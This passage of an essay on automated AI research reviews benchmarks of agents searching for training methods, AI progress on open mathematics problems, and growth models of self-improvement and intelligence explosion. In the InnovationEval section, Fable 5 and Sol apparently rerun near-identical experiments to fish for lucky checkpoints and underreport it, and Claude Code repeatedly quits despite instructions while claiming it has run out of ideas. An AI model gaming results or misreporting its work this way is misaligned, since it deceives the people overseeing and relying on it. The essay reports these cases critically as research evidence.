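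The way Prime Intellect chose which runs to continue also makes the scores look better than is typical. Fable's 2,726 comes from its best run, and a typical run would probably have done worse. This affects the ranking less, since the other models' runs were chosen in much the same way, but the promising models also got more time.

Memorization is the more serious problem. The models had no internet access during the runs, but their training data may have included the same techniques, and the newer models may have seen more of them. METR's discarded runs show that this can happen on the speedrun. Some of Fable's advantage over GPT-5.5 could come from better recall of what people had already done.

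Recall can't explain everything, because the weaker models found most of the same ideas and then mishandled them. Even if Fable remembered a technique that Muse Spark never got to work, that improvement was still available when Muse Spark stopped finding any, so the stall didn't show that no improvements remained. But recall matters a great deal to a forecast of new discoveries, because remembering a published technique shows nothing about the ability to find an unpublished one. A fairer test of that ability would run models as strong as Fable for a week or more from a record that has no successors in their training data, as METR did with weaker models at record 78.

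## Tests that ask agents for a new method

None of the 18 models in the August comparison came up with a new kind of optimizer, but nobody had required one. Prime Intellect had tried requiring it in May 2026. For two weeks, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) worked on the same optimizer track with internet access. They made about 10,000 training runs and used some 14,000 GPU-hours. The human recipe they had to beat took 2,990 steps to reach the target loss, and both agents eventually did better:

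| Stage | Codex, best steps | Claude Code, best steps |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 3,205 | 3,100 |
| Search with a novelty check | No improvement | No improvement |
| First continuation | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Second continuation | 2,950 | 2,930 |

The agents relied heavily on human work. They could read the contest's latest submissions, and Claude Code's winning recipe builds on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had posted there. Claude Code found it only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent, which then looked at the submissions again. Before the last stage, the human record was better than both agents' results, and the agents retook the lead by adding to the newer human methods.

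The novelty stage required every idea to be more than a recombination of methods from the public leaderboard, published papers and the agents' own earlier work. Both agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. Contestants were posting new methods during the same weeks, so there were new methods to find. The agents' failure is therefore evidence that they were weak searchers, and it provides little evidence about how many algorithms remain undiscovered.

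The ideas themselves may not have been at fault. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune the learning rate first, and Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to drop some promising directions too early. For example, they gave up on SOAP in the first search, but by the last stage both agents' best recipes used it for some of the weights. A good idea in the novelty stage could have failed for the same reason. The check may also have been stricter than the standard human researchers meet, because many human methods are closely related. NorMuon and MuonEq, for instance, differ mainly in whether they normalize after or before Muon's orthogonalization.

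Claude Code also kept reporting that it had nothing left to try. During the first search, it wrote "every marginal lever exhausted" and repeatedly stopped working, despite instructions to continue. Its later recipes needed 170 fewer steps. An agent's own report that it has run out of ideas is therefore very weak evidence about how many undiscovered algorithms remain.

### Rediscovering a method people had found

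Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests whether agents can find a new method when one is known to exist. The agents had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access. This is close to an ideal rediscovery test, because SDPO is newer than the models' training data, so they had never seen the paper.

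Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores at equal training times and excluded changes outside the task, that figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. It repeated nearly identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so that a lucky result would look like progress, and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up. Sol did the same without mentioning it. Owen (2026) addresses whether AI can automate AI research yet in the full report of the same title, and answers with a plain no.

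That answer is right about whole research projects, but the test can't separate insight from the ability to implement an idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing its study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

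To succeed, an agent must both have the idea and get it to work. If an agent often fails to get a known idea to work, its failure when it isn't given the idea is weak evidence that it couldn't come up with it. The sample is also very small. Two models that each had a 50% chance of success would both fail a quarter of the time.

*NanoGPT-Bench* uses many human improvements as its target instead of one. In May 2026, Intology ran Codex, Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch on it, and the agents recovered 9.3% of five months of human progress on the speedrun. They spent most of their computation tuning hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch reasoned about algorithmic changes more often than Codex did, but they tended not to implement them. The 9.3% measures what the agents delivered and leaves out ideas they considered but never tried, so it may understate what they could think of.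 It also applies only to models available in May.

### Changing how a model learns

The main finding of Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, is also that agents avoid the harder changes. The researchers collected ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and gave agents four hours on one processor to improve each algorithm. The agents could check their progress on a quick proxy measure. The researchers then ran the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with an evaluation the agents could not access. They tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and Kimi K3.

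The benchmark scores the original algorithm's performance at 0.1 and a perfect result at 1.0. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than 40% of the attempts did worse than the original code or produced no usable model.

A language model sorted the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only settings of the training run, such as its length or learning rate. In the other 122, the agent had also changed how the model learns, for example the loss it minimizes or the data it trains on. Those 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so part of the difference comes from the agents' ability rather than the changes.

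A model's reasoning setting affects which kinds of changes it tries. The share of submissions that changed how the model being trained learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest. The three GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.094 at the lowest setting, slightly worse than the code they started with, and 0.204 at the highest. A test run only at the lowest setting would have shown almost no sign of the improvements that the same models could find.

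However, an agent can change how a model learns without inventing a new method. In one project, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 17% of board puzzles. Several agents raised this to 100% by generating puzzles, labeling each step with the best move and training the model to imitate those moves. Another agent cut the perplexity of a pruned language model from 53.4 to about 13 by adding rounds of distillation, in which the pruned model learns to copy the original. These are large gains, but imitation learning and distillation are standard techniques, so the ideas are probably shallow or moderate on METR's scale.

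The low scores don't show what share of the undiscovered algorithms the agents found either. For the pruned model, a score of 1.0 would require a perplexity of 1, and nobody can build a model that predicts every word of ordinary text with certainty. Chi and colleagues also have no human scores for comparison, so an average of 0.250 could be a small part of what was achievable or most of it.

Changing the goal may produce more structural ideas than asking agents for novelty. Karpathy's original search for a lower loss produced two architectural changes. *Auto-Research Arena* gave agents running Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra nine efficiency goals for the same code. The agents produced 32 findings, including the reuse of a single layer, and their searches accepted 20 as improvements. Chen and colleagues argue that the agents often reached a known principle through a different mechanism. That could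 reflect insight or partial recall of training data, and they say their benchmark doesn't measure scientific novelty.

### Research questions without a score

All these tests give agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra credits for experiments and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed.

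The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality scored 3 out of 4 on one paper and 2 out of 4 on the other, at least as high as any other criterion. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented those as findings.

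Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

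Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the result agrees with what Prime Intellect saw in August, when weak and strong models had similar ideas but handled them differently. These agents had some insight, if insight means thinking of a plausible direction, but they lacked the judgment to see that their experiments were too weak to rule an idea out.

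### Predicting which ideas will work

A researcher with insight should be able to predict which ideas will work before running them, and this part of that judgment is easy to measure. Predicting well also keeps the number of experiments in a search manageable, as it does for the speedrun contestants who discard many ideas without testing them.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions. Five models then saw each change, the existing code and its score, and predicted the new score. These are the results for the 269 changes with usable data:

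| Model | R² | Right direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line fit. The last column is a calculation that assumes the effects of ideas and the errors in the predictions both follow bell curves. Under that assumption, the gain from the idea a model ranks first should be √R² times the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. Among 12 ideas, the best should be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the one Opus 5.5 ranks first about 1.1.

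Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would also do this, because extreme results usually come partly from causes nobody could foresee. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, a line fitted to predictions against outcomes has a slope equal to R², which would be 0.49 for Opus 5.5. The measured slope was 0.61, which means its predictions were slightly too extreme. When it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8.

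The scores may also overstate the models' ability. The researchers asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a range of outcomes. Some of the models' success may come from telling these harmful changes from the helpful ones, whereas in a real search every idea is meant to help. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

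The bell-curve calculation is least reliable for the rare, important ideas that forecasters care about most. A model can rank ordinary changes well and still rate as unremarkable the one idea in thousands that proves as important as Muon. This study included only ordinary changes, so it did not test for that failure.

### Do people invent more often?

A fair objection to all these tests is that people also mostly recombine existing ideas. In METR's classification of the speedrun, imported and adapted ideas account for most of the progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people and models under the same conditions on eight unpublished research tasks. A researcher, either a human expert or a model, describes experiments in words, and a separate agent running Opus 4.8 writes the code and reports the results. Each researcher gets 40 hours of computation on a single processor.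 The 24 experts had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, and the best expert attempt at each task is the standard for comparison.

Opus 5.5 beat that standard, reaching the same score with 2.3 times less computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Yet none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained an invention, which they define as a component that doesn't exist in the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. But the human submissions also contained no inventions; 72% combined published components in a new way, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed the structure of a published component.

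A lack of inventions on tasks of this length, then, doesn't distinguish agents from experts. METR estimates that inventing a method takes speedrun contestants far more effort than importing one, so anybody with 40 hours of computation may have little reason to try to invent.

METR is similarly cautious about the four speedrun records that credit an agent alongside a person. None is an invention and none is deep, but METR notes that four records are too few to show that agents are shallower than people. About a third of the human-era records since January 2025 were inventions, so four of those records drawn at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. The 153 runs in the August comparison are a larger sample. If each run had an independent 2% chance of producing a new method, at least one would have done so about 95% of the time. The runs weren't independent, because the models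 share so much training data, but on the optimizer track the evidence does favor the view that people invent more.

The reply also undervalues inventions by counting only the direct speedup from each one. Muon directly sped up the speedrun by a factor of only 1.26, but the agents' best recipes in May all modified it. Agents that are good at recombining methods could reproduce much of the human record for as long as someone keeps inventing new ones. A forecast in which automated researchers work alone has to assume that they can also invent the new methods.

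Most of the failures above came from models that newer ones have overtaken. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, Opus 5.5 uses computation about 2.7 times as efficiently as Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers. But clean scoring probably helps the models. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

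Since December 2025, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. In the apple-picking model, an agent that picks faster without reaching higher would produce this pattern. So would an agent with no fixed limit, if each further gain took much more computation than the last. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still finding improvements, compared with 21% of GPT-5's, so 40 hours is too short to show where the newer models would stop.

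## Mathematics: open problems before and after stronger models

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, so they can count at least some of what remains undiscovered, which nobody can do for training algorithms. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a well-known online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before his death in 1996. When Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) came out in September, the list had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. If AI models stall on such a list, an observer can count the problems they solved and then check whether stronger models solve any of the rest.

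### The plateau of early 2026

The mathematician Terence Tao described such a stall in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Terence Tao*, March 20, 2026). AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, and there were "like six hundred to go". For about a month, models had solved some problems on their own. Then that stopped, "not for lack of trying", he said. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every open problem. They produced minor observations and found a few solutions already in the literature, but no new solution by AI alone.

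The problems that AI had solved were mostly neglected, and almost all had practically no literature. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two meters, let loose at night in a mountain range full of walls of different heights. They had reached the top of the lowest walls, but they could not climb partway up a higher one and continue from there. Tao expected people to try again after the next big advance in the models, and predicted that "a few more will be breached". Cunningham and Shetty quote this passage to support their apple-picking model.

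Tao also said that in systematic studies, an AI tool solves any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time. That rate could mean that every problem has a small chance of being solved on each attempt, or that a few problems are within the models' reach and the rest are not. The three failed sweeps strongly favor the second explanation. If each of 600 problems had an independent 1% chance per attempt, a sweep would solve about six of them, and the chance of three sweeps solving none would be about 1 in 70 million. A fourth sweep with the same models would therefore have added almost no evidence about what a better model could solve.

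### A newer model on the same problems

The stall lasted about two months. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May, a Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

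The problem was already well studied. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. On METR's scale this would be a deep idea, a kind that agents had not yet produced on the speedrun. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

Announcements like this are poor evidence of what AI can do, because companies publish their successes and seldom say how many problems they tried or what they spent. Adamczewski and Bloom set up a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that looked especially difficult and interesting, all open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets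 a computer check every step of a proof.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. A difference of two problems could be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra again on most of the problems, often with larger budgets:

| Problem | Four other models, one attempt each | Astra, all attempts | Cost of each Astra solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on coloring infinite graphs | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
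| 126, on prime factors of sums | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 224 | 0 of 172 | |

On problems 74 and 126, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts and the other models failed in all eight, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Astra solved three other problems in only some of its attempts, which shows that there is no sharp line between the problems it can solve and those it can't. With more money, it might have solved a few more.

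At least five of the problems in the last row have been solved, although the row looks like another plateau because 172 attempts on its 56 problems produced no solutions. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's tests. Only seven of the problems Astra never solved fall outside the last row, so at least five of those 12 are problems on which it had failed repeatedly.

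Many of the new solutions came from a single release on October 6, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. An internal model had tried about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. That makes about 230 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. This rate can't be compared directly with Tao's 1% or 2% because the problems were different.

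The test changed along with the model, so the release was not a clean comparison between models. In Epoch AI's benchmark, a model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean. OpenAI's written proof on unit distances took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep known result from scratch. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Some of Astra's 172 failures may therefore have been failures to translate a correct argument into Lean.

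Larger budgets could also explain some of the progress. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results on August 1, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Brown added that the results included no Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize, "(yet)". On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

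Spending probably doesn't explain most of the October results, though. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000, a range that includes the benchmark's $300.

### The results of November and December

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came within a few months of a failed attempt. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic described asking its model Claude to try the problem. Claude could not solve it but improved a bound in a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect Claude's techniques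 to lead to a proof.

OpenAI's October release included a theorem that ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they were still possible. Until then, mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver. The theorem was a counterexample to Tao's observation in March that AI tools "either succeed or they fail" and are bad at partial progress.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Because a human expert took part in the search, the proof does not show what Claude could have found alone.

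Two more results followed within two weeks. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a matrix's permanent, a relative of its determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. It is a linear operation on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no smaller closed subspace into itself except the one containing only zero. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

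The stall Tao described therefore reflected the limits of early-2026 models at the budgets people gave them. It did not show that the remaining problems were beyond AI, and Tao hadn't said that it did. The forecast that stronger models would solve more was right, although "a few more" was far too low.

At the end of October, 51 of Bloom's 68 problems were still open, and OpenAI's model had produced no published result on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. The later results therefore don't show that AI can now solve every problem it is given. But these failures are weak evidence about what the next model can solve, for the same reason that the failures before March were weak evidence about later models.

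Long attention from experts doesn't exhaust a field, and this lesson from mathematics carries over fairly well to AI research. Erdős's problem 1 dates from 1931, and mathematicians had worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades before Claude settled it in a five-page paper. The study of neural-network training is much younger. If short solutions in mathematics went unfound for so long, then capable people having found few large improvements to the Transformer is weaker evidence than it seems that few remain to be found.

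### Where the comparison with training algorithms fails

Once a proof is in Lean, a computer can check it quickly. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, or more than 250,000 pages according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checks on the day it was released, and one independent checker went through the full exported proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, without anyone having to read the whole proof first.

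A training recipe has no such check. Unlike a theorem, which holds at any scale, a recipe can work in a small model and fail in a larger one, so somebody has to train the larger model to find out. METR's repeated runs could separate small speedrun gains from noise, but they tested only one small model.

Checking also helps during the search. Lean rejects a faulty proof at the step that fails, which helps a model locate the error. A faulty training program often runs to the end, and the only sign of the fault is a worse loss, as may have happened when Kimi K3 dropped the optimizer SOAP.

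Tao pointed out that Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but at first less accurate, because astronomers had been adjusting the older model for more than a thousand years. A search that kept only the more accurate model would have discarded the better idea. New training methods face the same problem when researchers test them against a carefully tuned recipe. Tao also doubts that anyone can judge a scientific achievement in isolation, since its value depends partly on what others later build on it. For example, Tao suggested that another architecture could have become the standard instead of the Transformer.

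Mathematical problems also usually have an answer. A well-posed conjecture is either true or false, and Epoch AI's benchmark accepts a proof or a disproof. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs. One or the other exists unless Lean's axioms can't settle the statement, so a model that fails on one of these problems has almost always missed an answer that exists.

Nobody knows whether an optimizer exists that would train large models twice as fast as Muon. Failed searches can't rule one out, because nobody can test every training algorithm the way Ying and colleagues tested every cell in their search space. The mathematical results therefore show how quickly a searcher can become more capable, but not how much it would find among untested training algorithms.

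The people who pose a problem also do part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it. An AI researcher looking for a new optimizer has no conjecture to start from. The optimizer contest provides a goal, using fewer training steps, but no method for reaching it.

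The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a closer parallel. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

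This was real progress, but it came from pushing a known method further, much like the agents' gains on the speedrun. Ease of checking can't be the only difference between this result and the proofs, because a computer can also quickly confirm that a curve has 32 independent solutions. The searchers had no guarantee that there was more to find, since mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. A search that stopped at 32 might have been too weak to find a curve of rank 33, or no such curve might exist.

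## From search yields to forecasts of automated research

To predict how automated researchers would affect AI progress, forecasters usually represent all undiscovered ideas with one exponent in an equation from growth economics, rather than counting them. The exponent measures how quickly research gets harder as it advances. Forecasters estimate it from the history of human research, so they make little use of the yields of automated searches.

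### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995, and METR used a version of it to analyze the speedrun. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it is:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, for example the hours of human-equivalent research that a fixed amount of computation can produce. The left side is A's growth rate. E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. With λ = 0.7, doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of the new researchers duplicate each other's work. This λ is unrelated to the λ in the apple-picking model, which stands for an agent's reach.

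The equation accounts for the stock of ideas through β, which is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. METR's figures imply a β near zero for the later speedrun. The equation has no term for running out of ideas, although fixed hardware must set some physical limit. Forethought accepts that progress would slow near that limit but sees no reason to expect the slowdown just above the level of the first automated researchers.

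Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computation c. Better software gets more research out of the same machines, so E = c·A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of A rises as A rises. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort, so the condition is r > 1. The equation then implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date, but in practice some limit it omits would slow growth first.

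Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in 1.5 months, and the doublings keep getting faster. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The threshold is the point where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

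Progress with r below 1 can still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Forethought calculates that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would be a 32-fold improvement in about 300 days.

### Estimates of the returns

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is simply the first rate divided by the second. These are the main estimates for software, with the whole US economy for comparison:

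| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | One average growth rate |
| US economy | 0.32 | 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication |

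Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much playing strength each update adds and count the tests they run on proposed changes. That count includes failed changes, information the speedrun lacks. The chess estimate is slightly below the threshold but too uncertain to exclude values above it. For the other software fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people publishing papers.

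Forethought raises the computer vision figure to an r of roughly 1 to 4, because prompting, fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run add to the gains from better training, and new capabilities may add a similar amount. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing quickly, and Forethought's forecast is for fixed computing power.

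These data are weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in every Transformer, which came largely from computer vision. Including outside researchers would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. Correcting other errors would lower it, because some of the measured progress may not show that new algorithms were easy to find. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that some of it may come from better training text, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that some may come from old ideas that became more valuable as budgets grew.

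The equation may also be wrong for this purpose. Economists developed it for economies whose research workforce grows by a few percent a year, and forecasters apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. We would probably learn more by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they find than by fitting the equation to the same historical data again.

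### Human returns and agents with limited reach

The estimates describe searches by people, so better data on past research would not be enough to forecast automated research. Cunningham and Shetty object that most models of AI research summarize the state of knowledge in one number, which counts shallow and deep improvements the same. In the orchard model, an agent's future progress also depends on which improvements are left to find.

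They show how the orchard fits into the Jones equation by defining A in terms of the apples left on the tree:

A = [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β)

When people work without agents, the share remaining is exp(−r_H·x_H). The logarithm of its reciprocal is then r_H·x_H, and every doubling of total human effort multiplies A by the same factor, as in the Jones equation. Agents working without people can never bring the remaining share below 1 − λ, where λ is now their reach, so the logarithm cannot exceed ln(1/(1 − λ)).

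With a reach of 0.3, even an unlimited number of agents would add no more than 0.36 units of human effort, where one unit is enough to pick 63% of the apples. This limit stays the same however much work people have already done. If r is 1.4, the agents can raise A by up to 53% when people have put in one unit, but by only 5% when they have put in ten. A forecaster who treated the same agents as extra researchers in the Jones equation would expect them to raise A forever.

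An estimate of r from the history of human research could also be too low. Automated researchers might have ideas that people never would, and that history contains no information about how many such ideas exist.

### Self-improvement in the apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which agents improve their successors. Each period is one generation of models, whose agents pick every apple up to their reach, λ_t. People pick some of the higher ones. The total harvest so far, a_t, then determines the reach of the next generation:

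λ_(t+1) = β·(a_t − ā)

Here ā is the number of apples that must be picked before anyone can build a useful agent, and β is how much reach each additional apple adds. (This β differs from the β in the Jones equation.) The density f(λ) measures how many apples hang at height λ.

Suppose one generation reaches higher than the last by a small amount Δ. Its agents pick about f(λ)·Δ extra apples, and these raise the reach of the next generation by f(λ)·β·Δ. Without human help, the steps get larger only if:

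f(λ)·β > 1

For example, suppose reach rises from 0.30 to 0.31. If f(λ)·β stays at 1.2, the next two increases are 0.012 and 0.0144, and reach is 0.56 after ten increases, including the first. If f(λ)·β stays at 0.8, each increase is smaller than the last and reach never passes 0.35.

Continued self-improvement depends on how many undiscovered ideas are only slightly deeper than those the agents can already find. If there were almost none, the process would stall even if a thousand deeper ideas remained, and to an outside observer it would look as though the ideas had run out. People could get the process past this gap, because they find ideas at every depth and those ideas also improve the next generation of agents. A shortage of deep ideas wouldn't stop self-improvement as long as shallow ones were plentiful.

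Easy improvements are probably more common in some parts of AI development than in others. Cunningham and Shetty guess that the main training stage has relatively few, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better on prompts and the software around a model, which are cheap to test.

Experiments that swap one model for another give some evidence about density. On the speedrun's optimizer track, Claude Fable 5 removed almost ten times as many training steps as Muse Spark 1.1 had when it stalled, so there were clearly many improvements just beyond what Muse Spark could find. But we don't know how much removing a few hundred steps from a small training run would improve the next agent, so the experiment gives no estimate of β. Cunningham and Shetty suggest a condition that is easier to check, based on an agent's time horizon, the length of task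 it can complete. Self-improvement is explosive if each doubling of the horizon lengthens the next generation's horizon by more than one doubling. They regard the whole model as only a proof of concept.

### Jumps and lasting acceleration

In most economic models of automated research, AI either makes human researchers more productive or replaces them, and in both cases better AI permanently raises the pace of progress. In the apple-picking model with a fixed reach, a new generation of agents speeds up progress only until the agents have found what they can reach. Progress then returns to the pace that people can sustain.

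These patterns are hard to tell apart when new models arrive often. Suppose people working alone double software efficiency once a year. A new model comes out every four months, and its agents add a single 25% gain before they stall. Three such gains multiply to 1.95, so the agents contribute almost another doubling each year, and yearly totals show progress at about twice the pace people could manage alone. If releases stopped, the agents' contribution would end within months, whereas the standard models imply that the faster pace would continue.

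Real progress is even smoother because, as Cunningham and Shetty note, companies keep improving the software around each model, and the models also help human researchers work faster. All of this makes steady acceleration weak evidence against the jumps.

### Computation as a rival limit

A forecast can also fail because testing ideas takes more computation than anyone has. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace E with a combination of research computation and cognitive labor. Whether progress can feed on itself with fixed hardware then depends on how easily labor can stand in for computation, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the symbols of the Jones equation, their conditions are:

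| Value of σ | What it means | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labor can largely replace computation | λ > β |
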